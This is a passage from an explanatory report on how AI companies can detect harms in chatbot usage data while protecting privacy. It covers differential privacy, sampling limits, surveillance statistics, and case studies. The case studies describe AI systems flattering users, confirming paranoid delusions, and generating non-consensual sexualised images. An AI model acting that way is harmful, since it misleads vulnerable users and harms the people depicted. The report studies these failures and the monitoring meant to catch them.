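Newer methods try to lose less detail. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) asks analysts to list their questions in advance, then builds a table of invented records with roughly the same statistics as the real ones. Some of the table's categories are those common enough in the conversations to survive the noise. A model proposes others from general knowledge to replace those that the noise has hidden. On WildChat, the table was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate on factual questions than the best earlier private method, but it did worse on questions about long sequences of topics. The model may restore a rare category that someone could have predicted, but it is less likely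 to propose a harm that nobody has thought of.

### Google's sealed hardware

Noise in the published results doesn't protect users from the company that holds their conversations. An employee might read the conversations, or the company might use them for another purpose. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system Google has built that also addresses this risk.

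Google first used the system in Recorder, an app for its Pixel phones that transcribes speech. If a user has agreed to help improve the app, the phone may encrypt a transcript and send it to a server with a list of the programs allowed to process it. The server runs these programs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to see into. The decryption keys go only to programs on the list, after the hardware proves that it is running the exact code Google published. A small model then sorts the transcripts into categories, such as reminders and business meetings, and only totals with random noise added leave the sealed area.

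An analyst can change the question that the model answers, but the answers always go through the same noisy count. Even a question designed to single out one person would produce a total that barely depends on that person. The system also withholds categories that contain too few recordings. Tandon, in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, gives the made-up example of a category for recordings about alien encounters.

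Google warns that current sealed hardware has known weaknesses. The hardware also limits what the system can do. According to Tandon, the system runs on ordinary processors without specialised AI chips, uses a 4-billion-parameter model, and handles up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. Google hopes to add faster chips and private clustering. For now, the system can count predefined categories but can't write descriptions of unfamiliar ones.

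### One conversation or one person

The "record" in the definition of differential privacy can be a single conversation or everything one person has contributed, and an epsilon means little unless you know which. If the guarantee covers one conversation and someone has had 100, her total epsilon can be up to 100 times as large.

| Release | What the epsilon covers | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Covid-19 symptom searches | One user's symptom searches on one day | 1.68 |
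| Urania's original tests | One conversation | 5 to 17 |
| Google's study of image generation | One conversation | 0.04 at most |
| Google's Recorder example | One user | 1 |

In the image study, a user with 10 conversations still has strong protection, with an epsilon of at most 0.4, but the limit rises to 8 for a user with 200. Someone who searched for symptoms every day for a week during the pandemic would have a combined epsilon of up to about 11.8. Protection for a whole user also weakens if a company keeps publishing results about the same people. Weekly releases, each with an epsilon of 1, could add up to 52 in a year.

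Whether a privacy guarantee covers one conversation or all of a user's conversations matters most for harms that build up over time. A woman who becomes dependent on a chatbot may discuss her loneliness with it every night, so a guarantee for single conversations protects her less than it protects someone who asks for a recipe twice a year. Urania's original guarantee covers single conversations, and Liu and colleagues left protection for whole users as an open problem.

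Razeghi's solution is to limit each user's influence before adding noise. His system, DP-SPIN, starts with a fixed list of concepts and gives each record a total weight of at most 1, which it can divide between several concepts. It adds up a user's weights and, if the total exceeds a limit B, shrinks them all in proportion:

adjusted weight = original weight × B ÷ (the larger of B and the user's total)

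Suppose B is 10, and one user has 200 conversations about loneliness and 50 about debt. The system scales those counts down to 8 and 2. Another user's 4 conversations about debt are all counted. The heavy user still counts for more, but only up to the limit of 10. The noise now has to hide a contribution of up to 10 instead of 1, so for the same epsilon it must be about ten times as large. Lowering B would reduce the noise but also discard more information about heavy users, who may be the people at greatest risk.

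Razeghi tested this protection for whole users on Amazon and Yelp reviews, not on chatbot conversations. Because the concepts stay the same, an analyst could compare them from month to month, which is difficult with clusters that change in every run. But as with any fixed categories, someone has to choose the concepts in advance, and here they must do so without looking at the protected data.

Even protection for whole users does not cover the people they write about. If five relatives each ask a chatbot about the same grandmother's dementia, removing one relative's data leaves the other four relatives' questions about her illness. Arnold's searches similarly included her friends' ailments.

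### Harm to groups

Published statistics can also harm people without revealing anything about an individual. Suppose a company reports that people who write to its chatbot in a minority language are twice as likely as others to ask about working without a permit. Employers or the police might then suspect everyone who speaks that language, including people who have never used a chatbot.

Differential privacy doesn't protect a group from suspicion caused by a published statistic, because the statistic doesn't depend on any one person. If the statistic were about speakers of a particular language, a speaker who refused to share her conversations would face the same suspicion, since the company would publish almost the same figure without her. Larger clusters and sealed hardware don't help either, because the statistic is accurate and the company intended to publish it. Search data carries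 the same risk. Stephens-Davidowitz's map of racist searches identified nobody, but it could affect how outsiders see everyone in the areas with the highest rates.

Small groups get some protection if epsilon is low enough. For a congregation of 20 people with one conversation each, an epsilon of 0.04 per conversation becomes 0.8 for the whole congregation, which is still a meaningful limit. An epsilon of 1 per conversation becomes 20, which is too high to be a meaningful limit. No useful statistic could hide a pattern shared by a community of 100,000.

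Tamkin and colleagues named group privacy as a remaining risk in 2024. Anthropic's system couldn't analyse conversations by place at the time, but the team published differences between languages, such as a greater share of Japanese conversations being about elderly care. In its 2026 threat model, Anthropic counts a sensitive revelation about a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation, as a privacy harm. What counts as small depends on the subject. The company is less worried about narrowing a cluster down to 20 people who like swimming than to 20 who want advice on ending a relationship.

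Anthropic leaves patterns in larger groups out of its threat model because, it says, hiding them would ruin the research. It says the people who design and approve each study should consider these patterns. This is a fair point, particularly for harms, because the affected group may be the most useful part of the finding. If fraudsters start to target recent immigrants from one country, a warning that leaves out the country will reach fewer of the people who need it. But naming the country could give other fraudsters the idea, or lead banks to treat customers from there as risks. A company could consult people from the group before publishing, or publish only a broader category and give the details to organisations that support the group.

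## Why rare and growing harms are hard to see in aggregates

Suppose fraudsters start using a chatbot to write letters telling parents that their child's school has changed its bank account. The chatbot handles 100 million conversations a month, of which 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, are about such letters. The company has never heard of this scam. Each month it draws a random sample of 250,000 conversations and groups them by topic. Assume, in favour of detection, that the fraudsters state their purpose openly and the models summarise every conversation correctly.

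### Sampling and minimum sizes

The monthly sample contains 2.5 of these conversations on average. If conversations are independent, the chance that it contains none is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. Most samples therefore include the scam, but two or three conversations are too few to publish. Annamalai and colleagues use a minimum cluster size of 50 as an example. With that minimum, a topic that makes up 1 in 5,000 conversations would average about 50 per sample and fall short by chance nearly half the time. A topic would need to make up about 1 in 4,000 to qualify in 95% of samples, and at 1 in 10,000 it would almost never qualify.

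These figures assume that all the conversations about a topic end up in the same cluster. If only 60% of them do, the topic has to make up about 1 in 3,000 conversations.

Two or three odd conversations probably won't even form a small cluster, because the algorithm puts every conversation into the nearest of a limited number of clusters. In their copy of Anthropic's system, Liu and colleagues aimed for about 150 conversations per cluster. Three scam letters might be grouped with 147 harmless requests for help with school correspondence. If the model that names the cluster reads 50 of the 150 summaries, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them describes a scam letter. But the model is instructed to describe common themes, so it would probably title the cluster something like "Write letters to parents".

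A larger sample would help. The company would need 5 million conversations to expect 50 scam letters. At the 2024 estimate of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, that sample would cost about $2,400. But at 150 conversations per cluster, it would produce about 33,000 clusters, and someone would have to notice the one containing the scam letters.

A growing harm will eventually reach the minimum. If the school scam doubles every month and total traffic stays the same, the company would see this:

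| Month | Scam conversations on the service | Expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 10 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 20 |
| 5 | 16,000 | 40 |
| 6 | 32,000 | 80 |

The scam would probably first appear in the sixth month, by which time fraudsters would have had 63,000 conversations about it. An analyst who could see the smaller numbers would have some warning, but it would be unreliable. The true number doubles between the first and second months, yet there is a 23% chance that the number in the sample stays the same or falls.

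### The cost of noise

Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result, makes rare categories even harder to publish. Suppose the company publishes weekly counts of users instead of conversations, and counts each user in only one category a week. It limits epsilon to 1 and delta to one in a million for the whole year, and splits both evenly over 52 releases, so each release has an epsilon of 1/52. One user can change one count by 1, so the company adds Laplace noise, a kind of random noise, to each count, with a scale of 1 ÷ (1/52) = 52 and a standard deviation of 52 × √2, or about 74.

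The company needs delta because the names of new categories come from the conversations themselves. If only one user wrote about the school scam, a report could not name it without his data. Epsilon limits the probability of that report to a multiple of what it would be without his data, which is zero, so epsilon alone would rule the report out. Delta allows it with a small probability, here 1 in 52 million each week.

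To stay within that limit, the company names a new category only if its noisy count is above a threshold, T. A category with one user gets over the threshold only if the noise exceeds T − 1. Laplace noise with a scale of 52 exceeds a positive number x with probability ½ × e^(−x/52), so:

½ × e^(−(T − 1)/52) = 1 ÷ 52,000,000

T = 1 + 52 × ln(26,000,000) ≈ 889

A new category therefore needs roughly 890 users a week to have an even chance of being named, and about 1,010 for a 95% chance. Weakening delta lowers the threshold surprisingly little, because the threshold depends on delta's logarithm. Even an alarmingly weak delta of one in a thousand would only lower it to about 530.

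A threshold of 890 users is about 1 in 280 if the company analyses 250,000 users a week, 1 in 11,000 if it analyses 10 million, and 1 in 1.1 million if it analyses a billion. Taking a secret random sample lets the company add less noise, so with a 1% sample the threshold falls to about 13 sampled users. Those 13 represent about 1,300 users of the service, so sampling saves computing time but doesn't make rarer harms visible.

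Splitting epsilon evenly is wasteful. It treats every week's loss of privacy as if it always took its worst value, when the losses vary at random and partly cancel out. Chen and colleagues use a more careful method of accounting, with Gaussian noise and this threshold:

T = 1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, δ is the delta allowed for the threshold in one release, and Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is the number of standard deviations that the noise exceeds with probability δ. With the same yearly limits and half of delta set aside for thresholds, their formulas give a standard deviation of about 34 and a threshold of about 190.

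A company can also choose its categories before it looks at the data. The category names then reveal nothing about users, so the company needs no threshold and can publish every noisy count, including those near zero. Google's system for analysing data from phones can use preset categories or discover them from the data, according to *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025). To discover categories, the system has to cap both the number of categories each contributor can appear in and the amount they add to any one of them. With preset categories, a single cap on each contributor's total can be enough.

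| Categories | Accounting | Standard deviation of noise | Users needed a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly discovered | Even split | 74 | 890 |
| Newly discovered | More careful | 34 | 190 |
| Preset | Even split | 74 | 200 |
| Preset | More careful | 33 | 76 |

For preset categories, the last column shows the count that noise alone would exceed in one week out of 100. That figure leaves out false matches, which can matter far more. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.05% of 10 million users adds 5,000 people to the count.

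Publishing less often also lowers the number of users the scam must involve before the company can name it. With 12 monthly releases, even the simple accounting gives a threshold of about 190 users, provided each user counts in only one category a month. But the company would have to wait for the month to end.

### Thirty false alarms a week

Once a company has a list of categories, it can check each one every week for an unusual rise. If it has 3,000 categories and its test wrongly flags 1% of the unchanged ones each week, it will get about 30 false alarms a week, or 1,560 a year. Even if ten new harms appeared that year and the test caught them all, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real.

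The company could use a stricter test, but then it would miss more real increases. Suppose it accepts only one false alarm every 100 weeks across all 3,000 categories. A category that normally has 100 conversations a week would have to rise by nearly half to set off an alarm, compared with about a quarter under the 1% test. One that normally has 2.5 would have to reach 13, compared with 8. *Assessing spatial variability in observed infectious disease spread* describes the same problem in disease tracking and reports that researchers disagree about how to correct for repeated testing, and that some treat an alarm as a signal to look further rather than as a formal test result.

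The figure of 30 also depends on the company knowing how much each count normally varies. The examples above treat conversations as independent, but users copy one another's prompts and react to the same news. If this copying and shared news make a count's variance four times as large as the company assumes, the test will flag an unchanged category about 12% of the time, and the company will get nearly 370 false alarms a week.

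### How disease surveillance handles false alarms

Public health officials in England and Wales have worked with a similar number of categories since the early 1990s. Every weekend a program checks the past week's laboratory reports for unusual numbers of any infectious organism. Enki, Noufaily and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011*, counted 3,303 types of organism in the records. Half never had more than one case in a week. Among the 2,254 types with enough data to analyse, case counts for 59% varied more from week to week than they would if cases were independent.

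The program estimates how many cases to expect from the previous five years, allowing for trends and seasons. It gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that an old outbreak doesn't make a new one look normal. It then calculates a score for each organism:

score = (this week's count − expected count) ÷ (alarm threshold − expected count)

If officials expect 20 cases and the threshold is 32, a week with 38 cases scores 1.5. The program flags scores of 1 or more and ranks them, so epidemiologists can start with the most unusual. It ignores organisms with fewer than five cases in the past four weeks.

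Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, tested the program against two newer versions. Nobody knows exactly when all the real outbreaks began, so they separated the outbreaks in each organism's records from the normal background, moved the outbreaks forward by a year, and added them back to the background. The old program raised false alarms in 1.63% of weeks and detected 57% of outbreaks. The newer ones raised about half as many false alarms and detected 51% and 53%. All three caught more than 80% of outbreaks that lasted at least seven weeks, but only about half of those that lasted one week. These programs had two decades of laboratory-confirmed cases to work with, which is much better data than a chatbot company has.

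Few chatbot categories have five years of comparable data, since companies keep changing their products and the models that label conversations. Methods that use only the last few weeks of data avoid this problem. *FluBreaks*, which applied such methods to Google Flu Trends, describes three that the CDC developed. The simplest compares each week with the average of the previous four. Another leaves the most recent week out of the average, so that the start of an outbreak doesn't raise its own baseline. These methods can still miss slow growth. A category that grows by 3% a week doubles in less than six months, but when it has about 100 conversations a week, each week is only about 7 above the average of the previous four, well within normal variation.

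A cumulative-sum chart is better at finding small, persistent rises. It keeps a running total, S, of how far the counts have exceeded a fixed expected level:

S this week = the larger of 0 and (S last week + count − expected count − allowance)

The allowance stops small random rises from accumulating. Suppose the expected count is 100, the allowance is 5 and the alarm goes off when S reaches 40. If the next five weekly counts are 112, 109, 115, 113 and 116, S goes from 7 to 11, 21, 29 and 40, which sets off the alarm in the fifth week. None of those weeks would have failed the 1% test by itself. With normal random variation, this chart would give a false alarm for any one category about once in six and a half years, which is still about nine false alarms a week across 3,000 categories.

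With a lower alarm threshold, a surveillance system detects an outbreak sooner but raises more false alarms. Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006) measured this tradeoff in *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* by adding simulated anthrax attacks of three sizes to real records of doctors' visits around Norfolk, Virginia. They compared a cumulative-sum method with ordinary diagnosis by doctors.

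| | One false alarm every 10 days | One false alarm every 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 94–100% | 82–98% |
| Detected before doctors made a diagnosis | 51–59% | 19–28% |
| Average time gained | About 1 day | About 8 hours |

Some health departments wait a day for a second alarm before they act, which could cancel out the whole gain. Whether frequent false alarms are acceptable depends on how much work it takes to check them. A company could dismiss many by reading a few cluster descriptions, but others would require staff to look at individual conversations.

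Combining data sources can reduce false alarms without relying on a higher threshold. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* tested methods that used Google Trends and other data to warn of Covid-19 outbreaks. A simple method produced 617 false alarms, one using a single search term produced 374, and one combining several sources produced 110. A chatbot company could similarly check a rise in its own data against complaints to banks or the police.

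Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when real events are rare. *Assessing 3 Outbreak Detection Algorithms in an Electronic Syndromic Surveillance System* reports that, on one Peruvian navy ship, the algorithms detected the only outbreak and raised no alarm in 97.4% of the other periods, but only one alarm in five was real.

### Known categories or new ones

The disease program looks for organisms that laboratories have already identified, an advantage that a company looking for new harms lacks. If someone has already thought of the school scam and made a category for it, the company can run a classifier on all 100 million conversations instead of a sample. It would expect 1,000 real cases a month, and chance would typically change that number by only about 3%. Open-ended clustering can find harms that have no category, but only after they have become fairly common, so it would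 miss the scam at this rate.

Fixed categories can also hide growth in a rare harm. At a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, the classifier would flag about 100,000 harmless conversations along with the 1,000 that involve the scam. If the number of scam conversations doubled, the number flagged would rise by only about 1%.

Formal privacy protection makes open discovery harder at several stages. One version of Urania, Google's private clustering system, takes keywords from users' conversations, keeps only those that appear in enough conversations, and has a model cut the several thousand that remain to about 200. A word for a new scam could be dropped at either step. The noise added for privacy can also create a topic that doesn't exist. If it raises an empty cluster's count above the minimum size, Urania gives the cluster random keywords, and a model writes a description from them.

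Chen and colleagues compared categories discovered in private data with categories a model proposed without seeing that data. They scored how far the resulting tables differed from the original data, with 0 meaning no difference. At an epsilon of 10, discovered categories did better on complaints about financial companies (0.104 versus 0.147). On medical conversations, the proposed categories did slightly better (0.075 versus 0.081), perhaps because a model already knows the common symptoms and tests. A new harm is more like the financial complaints, since general knowledge is a poor guide to something that has just begun.

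Chen and colleagues' own system, SHIP, combines two approaches. It uses 90% of the privacy allowance for each step to discover categories and 10% to check the ones a model suggests to fill the gaps. But it has to divide the total allowance between every question and every level of detail. Four questions at three levels make 12 steps, each with about 3.5 times as much noise as a single step given the whole allowance. SHIP also struggled with long sequences of topics because it treated each complete sequence as a separate category. It could therefore miss a user who goes from loneliness to daily companionship and then to a delusion, even if all three topics are common. Chen and colleagues leave the discovery of unexpected patterns for future research, so SHIP's good results on other questions don't show that it would find a new harm.

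### Searching in two stages

A company can get some of the advantages of both by narrowing the data before it clusters. Before the 2024 US elections, Tamkin and colleagues first had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, then clustered only those. Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude's ability to operate a computer, they did the same with conversations that used it.

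The gain from filtering can be large. Suppose 1% of conversations mention a school, and the company collects those 250,000 from a pool of 25 million. If every scam letter passes the filter, the sample contains about 250 of them, compared with 2.5 in a random sample of the same size. A cluster of 50 then corresponds to 1 in 500,000 of all conversations, which is a hundred times rarer than without the filter. If the filter misses 40% of the letters, 150 remain, which is still enough to form a cluster.

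The weakness of filtering is that someone has to decide where to look. An election or a product launch gives an obvious reason to choose a filter, but nobody would have chosen school letters without already suspecting something. A broader filter, such as a model's rating of how concerning each conversation is, would cover more kinds of harm, but it would miss harms that don't look concerning in any single conversation.

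Another option is to monitor the conversations that fit no known category. *Monitoring emerging pathogens using negative nucleic acid test results from endemic pathogens* similarly counts pig samples that test negative for a known intestinal virus, since an increase may mean that an unfamiliar virus is making the pigs ill. To reduce false alarms, it distinguishes a rise in a single week from one that lasts more than two weeks. "None of the above" is a preset category, so a chatbot company could publish its size with relatively little noise and cluster the conversations in it when it grew. But if 2% of conversations normally go there, the school scam would add only 0.05% to the total. This method is better suited to sudden, large changes, though a harmless new feature would often cause them.

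Testing in two stages can also reduce false alarms. If the company tests its 3,000 categories at a 1% error rate, then retests the 30 or so false alarms on a fresh sample at the same rate, about 0.3 a week will remain. But it might miss a real rise. If each test has an 80% chance of catching the rise, the chance that both will is 64%. The second test only removes rises that come from chance in the sampling. If a newspaper story about the scam leads thousands of curious people to ask about it, the rise will appear in both samples.

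The most useful second stage may be review inside the company. Anthropic's safety staff can already examine clusters below the minimum size for published results, such as a group of five suspicious accounts. They can then write a classifier for what they find and publish its count with added noise. The public could then follow a harm once the company had identified it, but would still depend on the company to find it and decide whether to publish the count. Internal clustering can also miss the scam if its few conversations are grouped into a larger, harmless cluster.

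### A single catastrophic misuse

Some harms are serious even if they happen only once. If one person gets a chatbot's help in making a biological weapon, that conversation has a 1-in-400 chance of being in a sample of 250,000 conversations from 100 million. Even if it is in the sample, the minimum cluster size will keep it from being published as its own cluster. Differential privacy would hide it too, because only one person is involved. Tamkin and colleagues say that their system is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns of this kind.

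A trend needs repeated cases, so more data doesn't solve the problem. Counting failed attempts might give some warning if many people tried before anyone succeeded, but a capable person could succeed on the first try. Attempts could also rise for months because of curious users who meant no harm.

Public health officials have faced a similar limit. In 2001, 11 people in the United States developed inhalational anthrax after a bioterrorist attack. Buehler, Berkelman and colleagues (2003), in *Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics*, judge that the outbreak was too small and too spread out for systems that monitor symptom counts to detect. Doctors found it by testing individual patients, and in eight of the 11 cases laboratory cultures pointed to anthrax within about a day. For the same reason, officials in England and Wales investigate any case of certain dangerous diseases,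 as an exception to their rule about ignoring fewer than five cases.

For a chatbot, the equivalent is to check every conversation for a short list of extreme dangers. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms among 100 million conversations a month, or about 33 a day. A team of reviewers could handle that many, but they would have no laboratory test to tell whether someone asking about poison planned to use it on a person or was writing a novel. They would also have to read private conversations, nearly all from people who had done nothing wrong.

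## What usage data has shown about harm, and how it can be checked

Anthropic's safety staff were using Clio (now Anthropic Insights) to look for misuse before the company announced it in December 2024. Most of the cases Anthropic has described involve accounts acting together.

### Misuse that Clio found

The spam network, the shared prompt for sexual role-play and the resellers described earlier were all found this way. Several of these schemes would have got past a filter that looks for matching strings of text, but Clio grouped the conversations by meaning. Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic banned the role-play accounts because they were coordinated. It doesn't usually ban someone for a single sexually explicit request.

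Staff also used Clio when they expected trouble but didn't know what kind, as in the two filtered searches described earlier. One search covered conversations in which Claude operated a computer, and staff used the resulting clusters to refine the company's safeguards and act against some accounts. The other covered political conversations before the 2024 US elections. Some of those clusters showed harmless uses, such as explaining the American system of government, but others looked suspicious enough that staff ran Clio again and read a limited number of conversations.

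Safety investigations skip the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can trace the results to accounts. These successes are therefore not evidence that the privacy-preserving form of the tool can find misuse. None of the spam conversations broke a rule, so without the link to accounts, a published cluster about search keywords would have looked like ordinary marketing. The resellers had only "several accounts", and a minimum number of accounts might have removed them from the results.

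Tamkin and colleagues describe the cases only in outline, and nobody knows how many similar schemes Clio missed. They say that Clio can't prove a pattern is absent.

Clio also revealed mistakes in the classifiers that Anthropic uses to flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues compared each cluster's average concern score, on the 1-to-5 scale, with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure explained about half of the variation in the other.

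The disagreements were more useful than the correlation. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because personal details made the requests look like attempts to track someone. They also flagged harmless programming questions about networks and security. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an extremely sexual and violent novel.

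For this comparison the researchers treated the concern score as the truth, although a Claude model had produced it. If the model and the classifiers both missed some kind of harm, the comparison would not have revealed it. Averaging over clusters also hides disagreements about individual conversations.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates the percentage of ChatGPT users who showed signs of serious distress but gives no totals. The last column of the table estimates totals by applying these percentages to the 800 million weekly users reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

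| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

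OpenAI warns that it had to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. When real cases are this rare, false positives could make up much of the total. If the classifier catches 70% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and never flags anyone else, the published rate of 0.07% implies a true rate of 0.1%, or 800,000 people. If it also wrongly flags just 0.05% of other users, the true rate is about 0.03%, or 230,000 people. The announcement doesn't give the share of real cases caught or the share of other users wrongly flagged, so readers can't tell which estimate is closer.

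Even an accurate count of distressed ChatGPT users would include some who would have been just as ill without it. To estimate the harm the chatbot causes, a researcher would need to know what would have happened to the same people if they hadn't used it.

OpenAI also reported that a model update had cut undesirable responses in these conversations by 65–80%. This figure depends on OpenAI's own definition of a desirable response. When clinicians judged responses for the company, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. OpenAI expects to keep revising its definitions and methods, and says future figures may not be comparable with these.

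A year later the company released its first report on teenagers, whom its regular usage statistics exclude. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered that release alongside a report that the system meant to warn parents had failed to do so. A count of the alerts a company sends would not reveal such a failure.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study disempowerment, a less obvious kind of harm. They call people disempowered when their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or when their judgements or actions don't fit their own values. Transcripts seldom show a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot that confirms a user's belief in a government plot has severe potential to distort the user's view of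 reality, whether or not the user acts on that belief.

Researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. It also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

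| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action at odds with their values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

In one cluster, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, treating technical glitches and chance events as proof. In another, users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them.

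More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. A model that answered "mild" every time would be within one level whenever the human chose none, mild or moderate, so it would pass the same test on any set of conversations in which fewer than 5% were severe. Sharma and colleagues also found some clear mistakes. For example, a scale meant to detect users who treated Claude as their master flagged users who made Claude call them master. The researchers advise against treating their figures as precise.

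Each conversation was also rated separately, so someone who consults Claude about every decision, but across twenty short conversations, may look independent in each of them. The count of actual harms is probably too low as well, because it includes only harm that a user revealed in the same conversation. A user who sends a message that Claude wrote and regrets it a week later may never tell Claude.

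About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of conversations, so the shift of coding to other products described earlier could raise the overall rate even if the rate for each topic stayed the same.

Anthropic keeps most conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

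The rise came around the time Anthropic released new models, but it continued for months instead of jumping at the release. It also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't explain all of it. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Anthropic's researchers found the rise by looking back, so it gave no early warning.

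User ratings would have been a poor way to detect these harms. People gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment, and to those where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were much less positive when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A company that watched for complaints might therefore notice the regret, but it would count many of the conversations involving false beliefs as satisfactory.

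### Who noticed chatbot-related delusions first

OpenAI's researchers had some of the earliest evidence that heavy use of ChatGPT might be harmful. In autumn 2024 they and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users, and followed 981 people they had recruited to use ChatGPT daily for a month. People who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study couldn't show that ChatGPT was the cause, because unhappy people may use it more.

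The results appeared in March 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The researchers' idea for reducing the risk was to suggest breaks during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company dropped the idea and returned to it only months later.

That same month, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other company leaders received many strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. The company's strategy chief told the reporters that OpenAI first noticed the new behaviour through these emails. OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

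The New York Times eventually identified nearly 50 people who had had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Its safety team analysed the sample that produced the October figures only after the company released GPT-5 that August. OpenAI published its first estimate of possible psychosis about seven months after the emails.

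Possible signs of psychosis or mania were common enough to be found sooner, but nobody had created a category for them. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a random sample of 250,000 weekly users would include about 175 people with such signs, enough to pass a minimum of 50, though a sample of 250,000 messages would include only about 25. Open-ended clustering might not have produced the category, because people's delusions are about many subjects and clusters based on topic would probably have scattered them. Among the delusional cases in a set of reports from users and relatives, 46% involved a belief that the AI was conscious, 18% involved religion and 16% involved a scientific discovery.

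One user's full record showed details that a percentage couldn't. According to Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, studied every message between ChatGPT and a man named Brooks. Brooks had no history of mental illness but became paranoid for about three weeks. Google's Gemini helped him escape the delusion, so neither OpenAI nor Google would have had a complete record of the episode in its own data.

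OpenAI now looks for conversations about suicide and self-harm, but having a category for them doesn't guarantee that anyone can respond in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages.

### Flattery that users seemed to like

The excessive flattery of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, is a more awkward case for usage data because the figures were misleading. In April 2025 OpenAI gave candidate versions of an update to some users, who preferred one version's answers and were more likely to return to it each day. OpenAI later explained that offline tests of the model's behaviour had also generally looked good. But staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version was too eager to agree with people and keep them talking.

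OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April, and users immediately complained about its flattery. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI first tried the new version of ChatGPT on some users, which is a good test, but it measured whether people liked the new version, and many people like flattery. In the same experiment, a classifier could have detected the problem by checking whether ChatGPT praised bad ideas. This check would not depend on users being honest about their intentions, because the evidence is in the chatbot's replies. Anthropic had built a test for flattery in 2022, while OpenAI was still working on one.

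Complaints didn't catch the whole problem either. Users noticed an abrupt change and objected loudly, and OpenAI went back to its March version. But Altman soon admitted that more than one recent update had been too flattering. The March version remained the default model for months, while some people talked to it for hours every day.

### Sexualised images on X

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X started asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter real photographs of women and children to show them undressed or in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them without the company's help. Indicator reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it examined on 31 December. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours,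 or nearly five a minute.

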